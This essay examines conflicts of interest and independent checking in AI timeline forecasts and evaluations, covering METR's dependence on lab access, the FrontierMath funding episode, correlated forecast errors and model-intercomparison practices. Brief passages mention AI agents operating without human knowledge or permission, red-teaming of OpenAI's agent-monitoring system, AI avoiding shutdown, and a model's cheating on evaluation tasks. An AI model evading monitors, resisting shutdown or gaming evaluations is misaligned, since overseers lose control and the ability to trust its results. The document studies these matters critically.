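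METR accepts free use of the companies' models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It depends even more on access to their unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission, is unusually open about the limits this dependence imposes. METR had needed company approval for some earlier reports, but not for this one. However, it let each company withdraw without public notice and remove non-public information.

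METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the design and smaller decisions. For example, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and it probably got more information this way than it would have by insisting on stricter terms. Still, if a company is missing, readers cannot tell whether METR never asked it or the company withdrew after seeing the findings.

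METR has reasons both to emphasise danger and to play it down. It raises money to prevent a loss of control over AI, but its access depends on companies that would rather look safe. It also advises companies on their safety policies. Outsiders may not see all of these ties, because the confidentiality policy described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) covers funding and relationships with laboratories as well as technical information.

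### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Some of the people behind these donations have also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part (Anthropic, 2021). Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money from his Facebook fortune. Tallinn has given Epoch AI $600,000, and Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports both Epoch AI and METR. The investors may since have sold their Anthropic shares or given them away.

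Coefficient Giving may soon depend more directly on AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

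TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for independent scrutiny of AI will increasingly rise and fall with the value of AI companies, so it would shrink in a crash just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Epoch AI holds AI stocks for the opposite reason, because it expects to need the most money when those stocks do well. Which argument is right depends on the cause of the crash. There would be less to scrutinise if AI had stopped improving, but more if a serious accident had scared investors. Even in the first case, forecasters would run short of money to measure the slowdown just as it began.

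### The FrontierMath episode

The clearest case of an undisclosed interest involves FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and left the problems unpublished to keep them out of training data. The best AI systems solved about 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%, and on the same day Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper.

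In January 2025 a contractor on the FrontierMath benchmark published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to the post, the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. Most had thought that only Epoch AI would use their work.

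Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised, as Fortune (2025) reported. He explained that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and said that it should have negotiated harder. It had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI then published the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

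- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- The contract had never prevented Epoch AI from telling all its contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

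Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that the held-back set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that it was still under development. He believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch AI had not yet verified it. So when OpenAI announced the result, nobody could have checked it on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

Fifty problems also make a fairly weak test. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Even without an unfair advantage, its score on the other 50 could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. (The standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or 6.7 points, and a 95% range is about twice that in each direction.) The test would probably detect an advantage if most of the model's score came from having seen the answers, but not if seeing them had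 added only five points.

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people who replied to the post pointed out that, without breaking such a promise, developers can run many experimental versions of a model on a benchmark and keep whatever raises the score. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but this was a different version of the model from the one tested in December, and the set of problems was partly different, so the gap does not prove that the December score was inflated.

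The benchmark probably cost much less than the roughly $13 million that Coefficient Giving had given Epoch AI by then. One reader estimated its cost from job advertisements at between $400,000 and $2 million. The influence of the benchmark's funder came from the terms of the contract, so a funder's share of the budget is a poor measure of its influence.

The secrecy also affected forecasters. The jump from 2% to about 25% changed their view of how fast AI was improving at mathematics, and AI Digest raised the reference score in its survey in response. Anyone who extrapolated from that jump was relying on a score reported by OpenAI, which owned the problems, and the public did not know until 20 December that OpenAI was involved.

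Epoch AI now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such agreements. Its client list shows that OpenAI commissioned more FrontierMath work in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data, so readers can now take the continuing relationship into account.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise jobs, and it eventually aims to automate all work. The news angered some people who had supported Epoch AI because they worried about AI risk. They saw expertise built with charitable money going into a business that would speed up what they feared.

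The founders' new interest is weak evidence about the quality of their earlier work where others can check it. Besiroglu and Erdil wrote the Chinchilla reanalysis with two others, and an outside blogger and one of the original Chinchilla authors largely confirmed it, so a reader doesn't need to trust their motives. GATE, which all three founders worked on, is harder to assess because it depends more on judgement. It can produce explosive growth from automation, a result that would suit people about to start an automation company.

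An interest can't have caused a belief that came before it, but the belief may have led to the interest. People who expect automation to be enormously valuable are more likely to found a company like Mechanize. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says that would-be buyers of Anthropic shares reportedly struggle to find employees who will sell, because many staff think the company is worth more than its current valuation. Their shares give these employees a reason to believe in rapid progress, but they also keep the shares because they already believe in it.

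Forecasters with a commercial interest in AI do not always predict early dates. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, and a business that sells training environments can do well in that time, especially if AI systems need a lot of practice to learn each kind of work.

Epoch AI would find it hard to prevent another such departure. If it hires people with a wide range of views, some will think automating labour is good and may act on that, but if it hires only people who fear rapid progress, its forecasts will reflect a narrower range of opinion. It could hire people of all views who agree to certain standards of conduct, but a rule strict enough to stop them founding AI companies would probably put off the most independent-minded applicants.

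### What funding effects in medicine show

Medical researchers have measured how study results vary with funding, which nobody has done for AI timelines. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did better on one of them, blinding.

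This does not show how much to discount a particular study, because very different causes could produce the same 27%. In this invented example, independent trials give a favourable result for 60% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that don't.

| Type of trial | Share of tested drugs that work | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Favourable results overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
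| Independent | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Sponsored, with better drugs but no bias | 77% | 60% | 20% | 51% |
| Sponsored, with the same drugs but biased trials | 50% | 60% | 42% | 51% |

In the second row, companies pay for trials of their most promising drugs, and a favourable result triples the odds that the drug works (60% divided by 20%), just as it would in an independent trial. In the third row, a favourable result multiplies the odds by only 1.4, though about four out of five favourable results would have occurred without the bias. Someone who knows only that sponsored trials do better cannot tell which row describes those trials.

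Trials that compare two companies' drugs are more revealing. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of company-sponsored studies of antipsychotics. Different sponsors' trials showed olanzapine beating risperidone, risperidone beating quetiapine, and quetiapine beating olanzapine. These results can't all be right, so choosing promising drugs cannot be the whole explanation. A company can get such a result without falsifying anything, by choosing the competitor's dose, the patients and the outcome to emphasise.

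A forecaster is free to choose the target, starting date and growth curve. An auditor who suspects that an interest has influenced a forecast should therefore look mainly at its assumptions, since the calculations may be flawless. The interest shows only that bias is possible, so she also needs evidence from the forecast itself.

Some direct evidence exists for AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers report. They also describe how Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, although it differed substantially from the version Meta released. A forecaster who uses developers' scores for the newest models and outside evaluations for older ones would overestimate the rate of progress.

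### Interests on every side

Laboratories need capital, and an early date for AGI makes their spending look justified. But they also want to avoid strict regulation, which gives them a reason to describe progress as gradual and manageable. Sarma and colleagues regard investment in AI as a fairly reliable signal because investors risk their own money. Investment is better evidence than a chief executive's speech, though investors may be relying on the same speeches and published forecasts as everybody else.

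Safety organisations raise more money when the danger from AI seems close. In late 2025 METR told donors that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, an appeal that would be harder to make if most people expected AGI in 2080. Yet METR has also published a prominent result that made the danger seem further off. In a randomised trial covering 246 tasks, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR probably would not have published this result if it released only alarming ones.

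Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun argues that current systems lack abilities they would need for general intelligence, and he has proposed a different architecture that would gain standing if he is right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and the widely read essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and would be embarrassed if AI soon proved not to be a normal technology. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong, any more than a salary for safety research makes a researcher wrong about the dangers of AI.

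People who review forecasts also have a stake in the results. RAND, where Sarma and colleagues work, has shared a large philanthropic grant with METR. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their review, under human direction and with human fact-checking. The review recommends that governments and charities expand the kind of evaluation that METR, Epoch AI and RAND carry out. This recommendation may well be correct, but it deserves the same scrutiny as a laboratory's request for more chips.

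Nobody knows how strong each of these interests is, so adding them up will not show which way published forecasts lean. Asking what a particular funder could have influenced is more useful. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded both Biological Anchors and Davidson's takeoff model. Biological Anchors had a median around 2050, and Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in about 2040, so the funder evidently did not insist on a date. But both start from the effective compute that AI needs, and forecasters who would have started from, say, the history of how companies adopt new technology received less support. A funder can influence the choice of method more than the result. Removing every conflict of interest would not make forecasters' assumptions neutral, because they also make value judgements when they have no stake in the answer.

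### How many forecasts are there really?

Agreement among several forecasts is weaker evidence that they are right if the forecasters were likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that there are m forecasts, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

If n forecasts had completely independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

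n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent forecasts. If each is typically wrong by eight years, averaging all ten reduces the typical error to 6.4 years. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to 2.5 years.

| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
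| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Extra forecasts soon stop helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. To see why, divide each error into a part that all the forecasters share, with variance s², and a part of their own, with variance u². The correlation is then

ρ = s² / (s² + u²)

Averaging forecasts tends to cancel out the forecasters' individual errors, but not the error they share. In the eight-year example, the shared error is about 6.2 years and each forecaster's individual error is about 5.1, so the average of a thousand forecasts would still have a typical error of about 6.2 years.

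Errors shared across forecasts could come from METR's data. If the recorded human times for its longest tasks are too long, every forecast that extrapolates METR's time horizons will be too early, however carefully each forecaster chose the other inputs. Shared errors could also arise because forecasters read the same blogs or work for the same few organisations. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

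Comparing forecasts does not reveal the error they share. If ten forecasters all give dates between 2029 and 2031, the errors specific to each forecaster are probably small, but all ten could still be wrong by 20 years in the same direction. The spread of the forecasts therefore understates the uncertainty, especially when forecasters have copied one another's assumptions.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives. Short-term questions give some idea of it. For example, superforecasters and subject experts have different backgrounds, yet both groups thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

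Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the recent shift towards earlier dates because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they describe as independent. Their own warning about shared networks weakens this argument. The three methods differ, but the forecasters using them may all have responded to the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT. If those events were evidence that AGI is closer, the forecasters were right to change their minds, but that evidence should be counted only once, even though it shifted all three kinds of forecast.

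Adding an eleventh forecast of the same kind to the ten above raises the effective number of independent forecasts by less than 0.01. An equally accurate forecast with errors unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1, provided that the average gives it enough weight. Readers could therefore learn more from a single forecast based on, for example, companies' records of real work than from a hundred new extrapolations of METR's chart.

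### Data that only the laboratories hold

METR and Epoch AI depend on what AI companies let them see. When developers keep their training compute secret, Epoch AI can only estimate it. Whitfill and colleagues had to rely on a press report for OpenAI's spending forecast.

The biggest gap is in evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would largely determine how soon growth could become superexponential. Sarma and colleagues note that the best evidence is internal productivity figures, records of code changes and data on research projects, all of which the laboratories own. Most public evidence comes from self-reports by laboratory researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. They may also be honestly mistaken, as the developers in METR's trial were about their own speed. A laboratory that published its internal data alone could help its competitors or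 attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

A company can mislead outsiders without publishing anything false, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose AI speeds up its research by 20%, and it runs five internal studies, each with a standard error of 15 percentage points. If it publishes only the study with the largest effect, the published speed-up will average about 37%. A company worried about regulation could instead publish the study with the smallest effect, and the average would be about 3%. Outsiders could not correct for either choice without knowing how many studies there were.

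In its pilot, METR got more access than most outside researchers have had. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing. METR could base its conclusions on this information but could publish only the parts each company had approved. Forecasters who want to use those figures in a timeline model are still limited to what the companies released.

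A laboratory employee who has seen next year's model may know more about AI progress than any outsider, but she may also own shares that would gain value if she forecast an early date. Outsiders may prepare too late if they dismiss her forecast because of the shares, or too early if they accept it because of her knowledge. They can't tell which mistake they are making until the company releases the model or the data.

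## How could independent checking be organised?

Outsiders can check a forecast without seeing the laboratories' data, but so far nobody has had the job of doing it. Sarma and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, find coding errors or test other assumptions. By then, individuals had made some checks out of personal interest, including titotal's review of AI 2027 and the refitting of the Chinchilla law. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 12 experts to rate research topics in AI forecasting in 2020, validating forecasts was already among the top priorities.

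Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to replicate Biological Anchors and similar models, build competing models with different structures, and set up red teams to look for conditions under which the leading forecasts fail. They also want a public record of the assumptions in each leading model, so that readers can see which assumptions cause the forecasts to differ. Universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships should share the work, and forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

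### RAND's own ties

RAND itself has ties to the people whose forecasts it wants checked. Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who built two of the best-known forecasts, gave feedback on its report, although so did the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. The language models that drafted most of the report come from companies whose progress it discusses.

According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of philanthropists provided about $38 million for Canary, a joint project by RAND and METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, which presumably left about $21 million for RAND. RAND's *Canary* confirms the joint funding. The money is for these tests, not for forecasts. The report's funding statement doesn't mention the grant, but it refers readers to a list of donors and says donors have no influence over the findings.

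These ties hardly affect the finding that systematic checks are missing, because anyone can look for such checks. They matter more for the advice to fund new institutions. Sarma and colleagues admit that these institutions may come too late if AGI arrives soon, but argue that building them unnecessarily would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting them. Elsewhere in their report, they warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Other fields have tried similar arrangements for decades, and their results are a better guide than this argument.

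### How climate scientists compare models

Climate scientists compare their models through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase. Each team runs the same experiments on its own model. In one, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises by 1% a year, and in another it suddenly quadruples. A third simulates the climate since the nineteenth century. Since every team makes the same change, differences in the results must come from the models.

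Governments pay for most of this through national research centres and weather services. Germany, for instance, contributes to the current phase through a consortium project under its national weather service (DKRZ's *CAP7*).

Committees choose the experiments. CMIP's *EGU24 Townhall* (2024) describes how a task team proposed a set for the next IPCC assessment, consulted the modelling centres twice, and got approval from a working group in March 2024. These experiments are optional. CMIP (2025) calls a smaller core set mandatory, though CMIP's guidance for modellers only "encourages" teams to contribute to it. Researchers and users comment on the emissions scenarios in a separate process with several rounds (Van Vuuren, 2026).

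Whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* reports that in the new set of climate scenarios, the highest emissions are lower than before and the lowest-emissions scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Anyone who quotes the worst case is therefore relying on a committee's decision. Pielke's *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* argues that the project's accountability and transparency have not kept pace with its economic and political importance, though it alleges no wrongdoing. A body that chose standard scenarios for AI would face the same complaint.

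CMIP's rules on errors are worth copying. A team that finds a mistake in its published data should record it in a public errata service before withdrawing or replacing any data. Users can also report possible errors, which moderators pass on to the team.

The comparisons have changed how people use climate models. In the previous phase, several new models simulated much more warming in response to carbon dioxide than other evidence supported, and the IPCC stopped relying on a simple average of the models for its main temperature projections. However, many of the models share code, so agreement among 30 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent models would be.

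### Energy models and budget forecasts

The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University has compared energy models since 1976. US government agencies and energy companies have paid for most of its work. Each study starts from a policy question, and a working group of modellers and users agrees on the scenarios. The teams report their results in a common format but don't have to publish their code, so the forum discloses less than an auditor would want.

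Its first study still found the source of a major disagreement. Models differed about how much the economy would suffer if it used less energy, and the main reason was a single parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace energy. Suppose that energy makes up 5% of the economy's costs and that other inputs stay fixed. If energy use falls to a fraction E of its old level, output falls to

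(0.95 + 0.05 × E^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

If energy use halves, output falls by about 5% when σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, is 0.5, and by about 30% when σ is 0.1. People who had seemed to disagree about the whole economy could now argue about the value of σ. A similar parameter matters in AI forecasts, which measures how well extra research labour can replace experiments when compute is scarce.

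Governments have more direct experience of forecasters with a stake in the answer. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and that this bias was greater for forecasts three years ahead than for those one year ahead. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Budget Responsibility took over the official forecasts from the finance ministry in 2010. The ministry still funds the office, which must assume the government's stated policies and may not examine alternatives, so ministers in effect choose the scenario. The office publishes its assumptions and a regular evaluation of its own errors.

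Independence removed a motive for optimism, but for most of the 2010s the office still expected productivity growth to recover, and it repeatedly had to lower its forecasts. Its published evaluations at least made this pattern easy to see. The office also has a legal right to the government information it needs, whereas AI forecasters have no such right to the laboratories' data.

### What this would look like for AI timelines

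A comparison of AI timeline models could start by having every team forecast the same target and run its model three times: once with only the data available at the end of 2023, once with slower growth in compute after 2028, and once with AI contributing nothing to AI research. The first run is a backcast, and the other two would show how much each forecast depends on growth in compute and on AI's contribution to AI research.

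Audits would still be needed alongside such a comparison, because each team would be running its own model, and someone outside the team has to read the code and trace the inputs. METR already does similar work on AI companies. Its staff review parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and in October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. No organisation has a comparable role in checking METR.

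Money is probably not the main obstacle. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If an audit of a small timeline model cost $50,000, 1% of those commitments would pay for 14 audits. But METR should not choose its own auditors, so the money would do more good in a common fund whose managers choose the auditors and pay them the same whatever they find.

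### Open code, changelogs and bounties

AI forecasters have already tried several cheaper tools, including publishing their code. The AI 2027 code was public, so titotal could expose a serious fault within about two months. The researchers who checked the Chinchilla scaling law first had to recover its data from a chart. Even with open code, readers can't tell where the inputs came from, such as the dates that the AI 2027 forecasters typed in instead of using their fitted curve.

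A public changelog helps readers understand why a forecast has changed. Corrections and small improvements moved AI 2027's time-horizon forecast more than two years later, but someone who saw only the old and new dates might think that AI progress had slowed. A useful changelog would show how much of each revision came from new evidence, from corrected mistakes and from a change of mind.

The AI Futures Project's two payments of $500 were a decent gesture, but bounties of that size will not attract many auditors. Suppose an audit takes 60 hours and has a 50% chance of finding an error that qualifies. A $500 bounty is then worth about $4 an hour, and it would take a $6,000 bounty to match a wage of $50 an hour. Bounties also reward finding bugs more than finding weak assumptions, because the forecaster has to agree that something is an error before paying for it. A fixed fee for the audit,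 with a bonus for serious faults, would also pay auditors who find that a forecast is sound.

### When opponents look for a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance on what would change their minds. The largest one in this field was about the risk of catastrophe from AI, not about timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later reported on the project in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

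The participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes. In this study, a crux was a question, usually resolving by 2030, whose answer would change somebody's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

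One of the top cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

There is a mathematical reason why cruxes promise so little. If a person thinks a crux has probability c of happening, their current probability of catastrophe must already be the average of what they would believe afterwards:

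p = c × p(if it happens) + (1 − c) × p(if it doesn't)

In an invented example, a concerned expert gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 50% chance. She would move to 25% on catastrophe if the crux happened and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the crux a 2% chance. He would move to 1% on catastrophe if the crux happened and about 0.08% if it didn't. If the crux happens, the gap between them widens from 19.9 to 24 percentage points, even though the sceptic's probability rises tenfold. If it doesn't happen, the gap narrows to about 15 points.

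The study did identify where the groups disagreed, which is much of the purpose of an audit. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups could also summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they failed to converge.

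The design has some weaknesses. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped find the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant only 31. The institute also picked people who disagreed strongly, who may be harder to persuade than most. It has published anonymised forecasts and its code, so others can check the analysis.

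The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This makes it less convincing to argue, as one reader did, that the case for high risk must be weak if superforecasters with excellent records remain unpersuaded.

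Adversarial collaborations in other subjects have done somewhat better. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About a third reported a change of belief, a quarter reported none, and the rest gave mixed answers. One team found that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction it was trying to resolve. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock also helped to run the AI study, so he has an interest in the method's reputation.

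A narrower dispute about timelines would suit the method better. Of the two curves that best fit METR's results since AI 2027 was published, one predicts an 80% time horizon of about 18 hours in early 2027 and the other predicts about 250 hours. The two sides could agree beforehand that a result below 67 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, favours the first curve. They would also have to agree on new tasks, because METR cannot reliably measure horizons that long.

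Readers who only want to understand a dispute may not need the two sides to meet. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses podcast interviews to map the arguments of leading optimists and pessimists, and finds that they disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about morals. This takes much less effort than eight weeks of discussion, but public statements cannot show what would change their minds.

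### Three objections

Several of the most useful checks on AI forecasts came from outside the small community that makes them. One was by titotal, a physicist, and in another, two statisticians found the flat part of METR's difficulty curve. But critics have some grounds to object that the people able to audit forecasts tend to belong to that community. The AI Futures Project, for example, helped to write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scored a survey that partly tracks the view of the future in AI 2027.

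An outsider can also be less skilled and still add more. Suppose that an expert auditor misses 40% of faults, and that a second expert with similar training also misses 40%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both miss a fault with probability

0.4² + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30

If the first expert misses 40% of faults and an outsider independently misses half, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. In this example, a second expert would be a better choice than the outsider only if the outsider missed more than three-quarters of faults. A sensible team would therefore include one person who knows AI and one who has never worked with the forecasters.

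A more worrying objection is that companies or officials could demand audits in order to delay action. The AI Futures Project published its full reply to titotal eight months after AI 2027 appeared, long enough for time horizons to double nearly three times at the recent pace. Waiting makes sense only if

chance that the audit changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the delay

If an audit has a 10% chance of preventing a $200 million mistake, it is worth $20 million. An official who would lose $30 million by waiting for the audit should act now and revise the policy when it is finished. Sarma and colleagues similarly reject waiting for experts to agree, because the experts may not agree until AGI has arrived. Anyone who asks for an audit should therefore set a deadline and say what will happen in the meantime.

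The remaining objection is that people scrutinise forecasts harder when they dislike the result. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's study argued about this. One thought sceptics have an easier task because they can point to the absence of past catastrophes, while those who expect a break with the past need a longer argument. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whichever side makes them.

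Auditors cannot settle that dispute, but they can apply the same preregistered tests to early and late forecasts. They could also ask experts to grade each input without telling them whether a higher value makes the date earlier or later. It is harder to be fair to forecasters who publish their work, because critics can attack the 300 lines of code in a released model but have nothing to examine when someone says that AGI is decades away and publishes no model. Auditors should count a missing model as a failure to disclose, because otherwise forecasters will learn to keep their reasoning private.

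### What a forecast should disclose

A forecaster could publish the following with every forecast, without waiting for anyone to create a new institution.

| What to disclose | What went wrong without it, or shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| The exact target, and any condition attached to it | The same survey gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation |
| Whether the headline date is a median, a mode or something else | The year in AI 2027's title was earlier than most of its authors' medians |
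| The source and range of each input, with guesses marked as guesses | Biological Anchors relied on a single rate of algorithmic progress that proved much too low, and AI 2027's simulation replaced a fitted curve with the forecasters' own ranges |
| The code, the data and a backcast | A backcast would have exposed the AI 2027 bug that made the median nine months too early |
| The rule for scoring doubtful results | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating |
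| A dated list of changes, with corrections separate from new evidence | Corrections to AI 2027's model could look like news about AI |
| Funders, financial interests and limits on what the forecaster may publish | Mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI was paying |
| A result that would count against the forecast, and the date by which to check it | AI 2027's authors treated new results as support for a curve that their model had not produced |
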